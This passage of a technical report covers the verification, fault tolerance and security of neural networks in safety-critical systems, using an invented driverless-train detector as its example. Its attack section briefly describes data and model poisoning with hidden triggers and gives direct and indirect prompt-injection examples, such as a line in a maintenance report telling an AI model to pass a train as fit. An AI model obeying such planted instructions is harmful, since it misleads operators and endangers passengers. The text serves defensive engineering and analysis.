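| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
| y | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

The lower bound on y is the lowest value of the first relu term minus the highest value of the second. For movements of 0.2, this is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many points in the square. For movements of 0.3, the bound falls to 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which is too low to show whether the property holds.

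The property nevertheless holds for 0.3. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, y equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. When x₁ is smaller, the second term is zero and y equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The calculated bound is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, with the largest difference, which requires x₁ to be 1.3. Interval verification can prove this property only for movements below 0.25, although it holds for any movement below 0.5.

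A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is incomplete if, like interval verification, it sometimes fails to decide a property. A complete verifier splits the problem into parts and, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample. In the example, one split at x₁ = 1 is enough. The bounds on y are 0.1 to 1.8 for x₁ between 0.7 and 1, and 0.1 to 1.9 for x₁ between 1 and 1.3. Both lower bounds are above zero, which proves the property for movements of 0.3.

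Many verifiers instead split on whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid most of these cases by using tighter bounds than plain intervals and by abandoning a branch as soon as its bounds show whether the property holds there.

### From ACAS Xu to networks with millions of parameters

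The ACAS Xu networks were an early test case for formal verification. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, takes five numbers describing the encounter, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases.

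The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for most of them. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. For each failure, a tool produced an encounter in which the network violates the property, which gives engineers a concrete error to repair.

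The competition, known as VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2026, 13 tools competed in its main track, which had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, decided 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the 24 sets of cases in the main track.

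| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

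The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the choice of cases. Nearly a third of the cases concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner decided all of these. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, by contrast, exclude cases that a simple method could prove. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner decided all 18 cases for the largest network but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The type of network and the size of the permitted change also matter.

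SuperSimple, which runs a gradient search and then an incomplete verifier, proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, which gives an idea of what complete verification adds. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it decided 149 of 150 cases, so a method that takes less computation is sometimes enough.

Engineers who want one figure for a whole test set can use certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves the answer stable. Stable but wrong answers do not count. Ladner and colleagues include results for a network that classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the correct answer stable for 66.0% when every pixel could change by about two grey levels out of 256. For another 6.6%, it produced no result within 1,000 seconds.

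### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the changes that the property specifies, and these can be very different from what happens on a railway. In one set of 100 competition cases, of which the winner decided 99, a camera in a room moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a moving train shakes far more. Another set contains a simplified object detector that uses pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and the winner proved 66 of its 72 properties. If the invented train's camera took pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the engineers shrank them to that size, the walker at 300 metres would be less than half a pixel high.

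Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. For the sentence classifiers, the designers rewrote each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning and converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing all these lists and required the classifier to give the same answer throughout it. The box covers more than the rewrites themselves, but a new paraphrase may still fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, so the 662 refuted cases do not show that 662 sentences have a rewrite that changes the classifier's answer.

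A proof also depends on the verifier, which is software and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one or a missing counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, incurred 94 such penalties, and even the winner incurred one. Some errors may go unnoticed, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, but the designers of this set had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so the score does not show whether ACT was right. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

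Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round at each step, and the rounding can differ between machines. A property verified by a tiny margin may therefore fail when the network runs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. Engineers make many copies of a picture, add independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, run the network on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives this answer with probability at least p under the noise, where p is more than one half. The most common answer then stays the same for every change to the picture whose straight-line length is less than:

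> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula is easiest to derive when the boundary between two answers is flat and lies at distance R from the picture. A noisy copy stays on the right side if the noise pushes it less than R towards the boundary, which happens with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. For a given p, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is safe for boundaries of any shape.

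Engineers cannot calculate p exactly for a large network, so they estimate a lower limit from samples, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so the hypothetical train would have to run its network many times for every picture. Noise with σ = 0.5 is also as strong as the contrast assumed earlier between the distant walker and the background. Without training on noisy pictures, the detector might well output "clear track", and smoothing would then guarantee that this wrong answer is stable.

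A radius of 1.16 also covers very few of the changes that weather and daylight cause in a picture. Even the barely visible darkening in the earlier example had a straight-line length of 10.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks classifies test methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). AESIA, which draws on the series, accepts statistical analysis as a way to demonstrate robustness but also calls for some formal analysis, while recognising that this is not always possible. In its example of a system that helps decide on promotions, the provider has no suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical methods instead.

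Part 2 sets out four properties that engineers can check, and AESIA explains the same four:

- **Stability** concerns how far the output may change when the input varies within a given domain. It suits classification, where the label should usually stay the same. The interval calculation above proved a property of this kind.
- **Sensitivity** sets a numerical limit on changes in the output and suits systems that produce a quantity. If the invented detector also estimated distance, engineers could require that a slightly darker picture change the estimate by no more than five metres.
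- **Relevance** concerns how much each input affects the output. On the train, a person could check that a high score comes from the pixels showing the walker and not from the sky.
- **Reachability** concerns systems that act repeatedly on their surroundings, and whether they reach a desired state or avoid a dangerous one.

Stability and sensitivity can overlap in practice. AESIA uses the 5% word test as an example of sensitivity, although a "true" or "false" label better fits its description of stability. Relevance is the hardest to turn into a pass mark because, as AESIA notes, two models can rely on different inputs and both be valid.

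Checking reachability and checking stability can give different results for the same mistakes. The invented train travels 53 metres, in 2.4 seconds, between the point 300 metres from the walker and the last point at which it can stop in time. If its camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector could miss the walker in the first 20 and the train would still stop in time, even though each miss might violate a stability property. But a single blind spot that lasted past the last stopping point would be fatal. Sasaki et al. describe a competition category for this closed-loop behaviour, in which tools verify a network together with the system it controls. They present it as complementary to VNN-COMP, where tools mainly check a network's output for a given set of inputs.

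### Inputs outside the domain

Outside the operational design domain, the detector's correct output may be a refusal, meaning a signal that it cannot judge the picture. In a test with gradually thickening fog on the invented line, the detector should find the walker until visibility falls to the domain's limit of 400 metres. Below that, a refusal should count as a pass, but testers who record only "obstacle" and "clear" would count it as an error. AESIA's guidance allows for refusals, since it expects a high-risk system to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when its robustness is no longer assured.

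Testing refusals requires measuring how often the detector refuses both out-of-domain and in-domain pictures, because a detector that refuses everything would handle every out-of-domain picture correctly. Suppose the invented detector refuses 970 of 1,000 pictures taken in the dark and 30 of 1,000 taken in good daylight. At ten pictures a second, it would needlessly refuse a daylight picture about every three seconds, and the train could hardly run if each of these refusals triggered the brakes.

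A runtime monitor would have to examine the images themselves, because checking the weather and the timetable is not enough to decide when to refuse an input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes between inputs outside the operational design domain, inputs unlike the training data and inputs that the model cannot handle. Its experiments corrupted runway images but left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged, so checking those data against the domain could not detect the corruption. Similarly, a train with a frosted lens in clear weather is inside its domain according to the weather report, but its images may be useless.

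A system that refuses when its detector's confidence is low will not react to a person the detector misses, because a missed person has no confidence score. Mahin and colleagues measured how closely confidence matched correctness. For YOLO11m, the average mismatch was small and fell from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, even though recall for people dropped by about a third. The measure covers only the objects that the detector reports, so missed people do not affect it.

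## Errors during execution

The tests described so far assume that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly. An execution error is a wrong value that arises while the model runs, even though the input was good. Such an error can make a well-trained detector return a low score for a clear picture of a pedestrian.

Some execution errors start outside the chip, when a high-energy particle or a change in voltage flips a stored bit without damaging the hardware. Engineers call these soft errors. Others come from defects caused by manufacturing or wear, and a defective processor may pass its checks but still occasionally return a wrong result. When hardware produces a wrong result without warning, engineers call it silent data corruption, whatever the cause. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. Engineers usually convert a network before installing it on a vehicle's computer, which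 changes the arithmetic even if the hardware is sound.

### One flipped bit

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction f. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

> (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign and fraction are 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes this weight, with bits numbered from 0 (the lowest) to 31.

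| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0.50000006 |
| 22 (highest fraction bit) | 0.75 |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1 |
| 24 | 0.125 |
| 29 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 31 (sign) | −0.5 |

Flipping bit 30 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Flipping any of the other 31 bits leaves the weight between −0.5 and 1.

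Suppose this weight belongs to the invented detector and multiplies an input of 0.8, contributing 0.4 to a sum of several hundred terms. Flipping any bit except bit 30 changes the sum by at most 0.8. Later layers may shrink the change further, and a ReLU removes it if the sum is negative both before and after the flip. The brake logic only checks whether the final score exceeds 0.5, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.91 has no effect on the train. Most flips are therefore masked, meaning the error never reaches the output.

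With bit 30 flipped, the same weight contributes 1.4 × 10³⁸, which is far larger than every other term. Depending on the signs of later weights, the score may go to 1, so that the train brakes unnecessarily, or to 0, so that it fails to detect the walker. Even this flip is harmless for a picture in which the weight's input is zero.

The calculation can also overflow. The largest number in this format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and anything bigger becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and "NaN is greater than 0.5" is false. The invented brake logic would therefore treat a NaN as clear track. Its engineers should reverse the test, so that the train brakes unless the score is at most 0.5.

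The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A bit flip in an intermediate value spoils one picture, which the invented train can do without, but a flip in a stored weight affects every picture until someone reloads the weights.

### Measuring the effect by fault injection

To find out how often faults matter, engineers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. They first choose a fault model, which defines what faults can occur and where, such as one flipped bit in one weight. They run the network without a fault to get a reference output, then inject a randomly chosen fault and run the network again on the same input. If the outputs match, the fault was masked. If the program stops or the hardware reports an error it cannot correct, they record a crash. If the run finishes normally but the output differs, they record a silent corruption.

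Suppose the engineers of the invented train inject 1,000 faults, of which 880 leave the output unchanged, 80 cause a crash and 40 cause silent corruption. The estimated rate p of silent corruption is 4%. With n injections, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a rate of 2.8% to 5.2% per fault. To convert it to a rate per hour, the engineers also need the number of faults per hour, which injection cannot measure.

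Testing every possible fault is feasible only for small networks. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) tested every possible fault in the intermediate values of ResNet8, a small image classifier, which took 9,437,184 injections. They showed that a sample of 34,934 injections was enough to estimate the failure rates with average errors within their target of one percentage point. Their method took 28 minutes, while an earlier sampling method with the same target needed 740,354 injections and took over seven hours.

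The saving is possible because, in this number format, the effect of flipping a bit depends on the stored value. Flipping bit 30 makes 0.5 enormous but makes 3 almost zero, because that bit is 0 in 0.5 and 1 in 3. Bires and colleagues therefore group values that respond similarly to a flip, sample each group, and average the groups' failure rates in proportion to their size. If, for example, 90% of a layer's values are in a group where flipping bit 30 changes the answer 30% of the time, and the rest are in a group where it does so 1% of the time, the layer's failure rate for that bit is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 1%, or 27.1%.

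An early study, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), found that a network's resilience depends on its values, as well as on its data types, its layer types and how the hardware reuses data. *Ares*, another early study, reports that fault tolerance can differ by a factor of up to 2,781 between layers of one network, and that intermediate values can be up to 50 times more resilient than weights.

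### Failure rates in recent studies

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, tested six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters by flipping bits in the registers of a graphics processor (GPU) as it executed instructions. They did 4,000 runs per model. On average, one flip caused a crash or a silent corruption in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 78.3% chance of being harmless, eight flips would cause either failure in 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs, so the faults seem to act almost independently.

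Most of these failures were crashes, because many registers hold memory addresses and a wrong address often stops the program. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-flip runs on each model, Chai and colleagues observed 200 silent corruptions, about 1.1% of all runs. A train can brake after a crash if the brake logic detects that the scores have stopped, so the 1.1% matters more for safety than the 21.7%.

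Flips of bit 30 silently corrupted the output in up to 24.2% of runs on the Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 0.5% for the low-order bits. With 500 runs per bit, the 95% interval around 24.2% is roughly 20% to 28%. In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, a single flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, as expected from the calculation for the weight of 0.5.

Chai and colleagues count any change in the generated text as a corruption, even if the answer is still right. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured accuracy instead. They injected one flip per trial into the weights or intermediate values of three language models, with ten trials for each test item across 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and up to 5.01 on mathematics and programming. Flips after the first generated word hardly mattered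 when a task required only a single-letter answer.

The two studies differ on which layers need protection. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy held up after faults in the early and middle layers but fell after faults in the last three or four, where fewer calculations remain to dampen an error. Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was among the most vulnerable in several models, with an error rate near 30% in the larger Llama model. The studies used different language models, fault models and measures of failure, any of which could explain the difference. Engineers who want to protect only part of a network therefore need to test that network, and an image detector may behave differently from the language models in both studies.

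### How realistic the injected faults are

A single flipped bit is a reasonable model of a particle strike on memory but a poor model of a defective processor. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) reports simulations of a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates, with individual signals fixed permanently at 0 or 1, as a physical defect might fix them. Of the roughly 600 million corrupted values produced, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were other valid but wrong numbers, and 1.0% were NaN or infinity. Fewer than 40% of the valid, nonzero numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit.

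For the hypothetical train, a score of 0 means "clear track", so if a defect zeroed the final score, the brake logic would receive that value even when there was an obstacle. The designers could reserve 0 as an error code and use another number for a clear track.

Tests with real radiation don't need a fault model, but they require time in a particle beam. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports seven interruptions of the operating system and one silent corruption in which the accelerator kept outputting the same class. A detector stuck on "clear track" in this way would keep running, and a monitor that only checks whether scores arrive would miss the fault.

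Random injection can also miss rare faults with severe effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched for the weight bits and the moments when a flip would do the most harm, such as making a car accelerate or steer unintentionally. They found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method. A system with a low average failure rate can therefore still have a small set of bits that can cause an accident when flipped, and these are the bits to protect first.

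### What large operators have measured

Estimates of how often faults occur have to come from machines in service. The best public figures come from training large language models, which uses thousands of processors for weeks and so exposes rare faults. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) states that the company could expect silent corruption to affect training every week or two. According to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*, Meta reported six silent corruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, which is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

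*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. The team was running a purpose-built detection system, which may be why the rate is higher than Meta's. All such counts omit undetected corruptions.

The faults are spread less evenly than these averages suggest. The 18 incidents came from only 13 GPUs, and Lei and colleagues attribute all of them to lasting faults that recur on the same device. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Defective chips are therefore a much larger source of faults in data centres than cosmic rays.

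Testing new chips finds only some of the defective ones. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared only after about a year in service, which suggests wear. When the engineers replayed the work that had exposed the fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

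Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report a better result for one standard diagnostic suite, which found about 70% but takes hours per GPU. They also found that a matrix multiplication on one faulty GPU went wrong only when the numbers fell within certain ranges, which is one reason any fixed test can miss a defect.

A hypothetical fleet of 500 trains, each running one processor for 12 hours a day, would accumulate 2.2 million processor-hours a year. At ByteDance's rate, the fleet would have about one silent corruption a year. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to a computer on a train, which has a different chip, workload and temperature. The clustering of faults may be a more useful lesson than the rate. After an unexplained wrong score, the operator should take the computer that produced it out of service and test it with the pictures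 it was processing at the time.

Corruption during training can do lasting harm, because the wrong values may end up in the finished weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on defective ones that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service. Most of the disturbances were small, yet the models could end up with different weights, and the training error sometimes jumped. For the invented detector, such corruption would be a development fault introduced by a tool, like the missing labels. Ordinary tests of the finished network could reveal it, because the damage would be present every time the network runs.

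Far fewer figures exist for models in use. Meta warns that a single defective device can give thousands of users wrong results, and that the errors can bypass privacy or integrity rules, but it does not publish a separate rate.

### Defences and what they miss

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra check bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64 bits of data. The usual scheme corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. It would repair the weight of 0.5 before the network used it. But it does not check arithmetic, so if the processor miscalculates a product, the memory stores the wrong number with valid check bits. Zheng and colleagues report that the memory in their affected machines had this protection and was not the source of the corruption. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, an Amazon study, notes that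 such techniques leave some hardware blocks unprotected.

**Clamping** limits each intermediate value to the range that engineers observed in fault-free runs. If a layer of the hypothetical detector never produced a value above 10 in testing, the computer would replace 1.4 × 10³⁸ with 10, and the rest of the network would probably still work. This takes only one or two comparisons per value. Clamping misses every error within the range, including the zeros that made up half of the corruptions in the simulations by Tung and colleagues. Engineers must also handle NaN explicitly, because some clamping functions let it through. A limit based on test pictures may also cut off a legitimate value when the detector processes an unusual picture.

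More elaborate range checks catch more errors but still miss some. *TrainSDC* (2026) combines a guard on signal growth with recomputing part of each attention layer during the training of two small language models. This method raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It detected 78% of events in one model and 86% in the other when the experimenters corrupted 100,000 values at once, but only 41% and 43% when they corrupted ten.

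**Checksums** test matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's arithmetic. If C is the product of matrices A and B, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. For example:

> A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, gives the same totals, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54, the first row adds up to 73 instead of 41, which reveals an error of 32 in that row. The same check on the columns shows that the error is in the second column, so the computer can subtract 32 and continue.

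Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications, and the row check adds only a million, plus some additions. The check misses errors that cancel out within a row. It also misses a weight that was wrong before the calculation began, because both sides use the same wrong B. Storing the row sums of the original weights in advance allows the check to catch this error. Operations other than matrix multiplication need their own checks. This matters because Zheng and colleagues found that units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than those for matrix products.

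Because of rounding in the low-precision formats common in AI, the two sides of the check rarely agree exactly, so a strict limit on the difference produces false alarms and a loose one misses errors. Lei and colleagues calculate the checksums at higher precision and treat a mismatch as only a possible error. The system then repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. Together with their other checks, this slowed training by 0.86%. Networks that use whole numbers avoid the rounding problem within each matrix product, and *ReaLM* (2025) develops a statistical form of the checksum for language models that use them.

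**Running the network twice** and comparing the outputs covers all its operations. This doubles the computation, and correcting an error by majority vote requires a third run, as Tung and colleagues point out. Two runs on the same chip can still produce the same wrong output if a lasting defect affects both in the same way, or if both read the same damaged weight. Using a second chip with its own copy of the weights removes these weaknesses, but both copies still share any mistake the network learned, which is a reason to add a channel of a different kind.

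The comparison works only if a healthy machine gives identical results every time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the requirements for Google's machines, partly for this reason. Zheng and colleagues found that repeatable training at ByteDance was not measurably slower. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system avoids most of the duplicate computation by repeating only the training steps with suspicious measurements. It then compares checksums from each device to find the faulty one. Errors that don't affect the measurements don't trigger a repeat.

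The hypothetical train could run every image twice on its existing computer if it processed five images a second instead of ten. It would still have about 12 chances to detect the walker in the 2.4 seconds before the last stopping point.

### The tested model and the one that runs

None of these defences shows that the network on the train is equivalent to the one that passed the tests. Engineers usually train and test a network on large GPUs with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. To fit it onto a small embedded computer, they often quantise it, which means storing its numbers in a coarser format.

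Suppose the hypothetical detector stores each weight as a whole number of hundredths, from −128 to 127. A weight of 0.503 becomes 50 hundredths, or 0.50. Rounding changes weights within the range by at most 0.005, but it affects nearly all of them. It is most likely to impair the detection of distant pedestrians, because a person 8 pixels high may change the values inside the network by less than one step of the new format.

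Quantisation also changes the effect of a flipped bit. Flipping the top bit of the stored number 50 turns it into −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. No flip can move a weight by more than 1.28, so the jump to 10³⁸ is impossible. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that resilience depends on the data type. But Meta warns that quantisation during training puts more information into each bit and so makes corruption more harmful. Fault-injection results for the 32-bit network therefore do not apply to the quantised one.

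Compilers, the programs that translate the network into instructions for a particular chip, cause smaller differences. They may merge operations or reorder additions, which can change the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 1. These differences are usually tiny inside a network, but they could turn a score of 0.5000001 on the test machine into 0.4999999 on the train, which would then fail to brake.

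An overall score can hide such changes. If the converted detector misses 20 people the original found and finds 20 the original missed, its recall is the same. The engineers should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture and examine every case in which the decision changes.

Aviation guidance treats the conversion as a development step with its own verification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has separate sections on verifying the learning process, implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model. The sequence comes from a W-shaped development process, which also appears in *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean. In the first half of the W, engineers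 prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second, they implement the model, verify it again and integrate it into the system.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing joint guidelines on machine learning in aircraft. Their committee, created in 2019, has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the US aviation regulator. Under an earlier outline of the guidelines, engineers would implement and verify the inference model by traditional methods.

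Traditional methods suit this step because, unlike the rest of machine learning, it has an exact specification. The trained network's output for each picture is the correct output for the converted version, so the engineers can check the conversion without defining what counts as an obstacle. If the conversion preserves the arithmetic, they can require identical outputs. A quantised network will not match exactly, so they have to set a tolerance for the scores and then repeat the recall and robustness tests on the train's computer.

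## Cybersecurity and the deliberate attacker

An attacker can make a network fail even if it passed its tests, was converted correctly for the train's computer and runs on sound hardware. Cybersecurity protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability from such attacks. Much of this work is the same for a driverless train as for any other computer system. Someone who steals a technician's password, for example, could switch off the invented train's detector or replace its weights. The usual remedies apply, such as stronger logins, software updates and separate networks.

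*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity and covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft European standard, makes the same division.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the software had no bugs and nobody had broken into the computer. A patterned board beside the track could stop the invented detector from seeing a walker even while the camera, the network and the brake logic all ran exactly as built. The weakness is in the learned component, so there is no faulty line of code to patch, and retraining may only move the weakness elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often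 prove security under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

Many attacks combine an ordinary security weakness with a weakness of the learned component. An intruder who replaces the model's weights gets in through an ordinary weakness, but the change is hard to notice because nobody can tell by reading millions of weights that the detector has become worse.

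### Attack classes

The table lists the main classes. The invented train has no language model, so the last two rows cover a hypothetical case in which the operator also uses one to read maintenance reports and recommend which trains are fit for service.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Property damaged | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | Mainly integrity | A patterned board hides a walker |
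| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training data | Integrity if chosen inputs go wrong, availability if the whole model becomes useless | A contractor adds pictures of people in a certain jacket, labelled "clear track" |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters, or supplies a model with altered ones | Integrity or availability | A supplier delivers a network with a hidden trigger |
| Confidentiality attack | Works out the training data or the model from its outputs | Confidentiality | A competitor reconstructs the detector from its scores |
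| Direct prompt injection | Gives a language model instructions that conflict with its intended use | Any of the three | A user gets the assistant to reveal restricted reports |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will read later | Any of the three | A line in a report tells the assistant to pass the train as fit |

Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity" more broadly than the 2004 taxonomy, which defines it as the absence of improper alterations to the system. For them, an integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes a model produce the attacker's preferred output. The board beside the track therefore counts as a violation, even though it alters nothing inside the train.

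The same technique can also damage different properties. A board that the detector mistakes for a person is an evasion attack too, but it damages availability by stopping the train. Energy-latency attacks also damage availability, using inputs that take a model unusually long to process. If such an input slowed the invented detector from ten pictures a second to one every two seconds, the detector would process only one picture in the 2.4 seconds before the last stopping point.

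Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and attacks designed on one model often work on another. A stolen copy of the detector would help with evasion, because the attacker could test attacks on it in private.

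### Does passing robustness tests make a component secure?

An engineer on the invented train might argue as follows:

1. The detector passed its robustness tests.
2. An attack is one more disturbance.
3. Therefore the detector is secure.

Suppose the first premise is true and the detector did well on a fair sample of dark, foggy and noisy pictures. The second premise has some support, since the 2004 taxonomy classes attacks as external faults, which its definition of robustness covers.

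The premise fails because a tester samples disturbances to estimate how often they cause a failure, while an attacker looks for one that will cause a failure, however rare it is.

Suppose that the detector's computer stores 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, and that flipping any one of 10 critical bits would make the detector miss people. These figures are invented. A random flip hits a critical bit with a probability of

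> 10 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in a billion. If each of 500 trains suffered one random flip a day, the operator would wait about 4,400 years on average for a critical one. An attacker who can choose the bit hits a critical one every time.

Redundancy widens the gap between random faults and deliberate attacks. If the train has two computers with separate memories and each suffers one random flip, the probability that both flips are critical is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. If an attacker can reach both computers and choose which bits to flip, the probability is still 1. Multiplying the two small probabilities is valid only when the flips are independent, and a coordinated attack makes them dependent, which is one reason to analyse safety and security together.

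An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from each failure should need fewer attempts. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts an attacker as successful if one attack works, and criticises developers who test their defences only against a few existing attacks.

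The engineer could strengthen the argument by replacing the sampled tests with formal verification. A proof holds for every change in the set it covers, whether bad luck or an attacker causes it. But an attacker can make a change outside that set, for example by putting a board beside the track.

Even if the second premise were true, the conclusion would be too broad. Robustness tests check a finished model's outputs on certain inputs. They don't show whether someone can steal the weights, or whether the training data contained a trigger that no test image includes.

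### Deliberate bit flips in GPU memory

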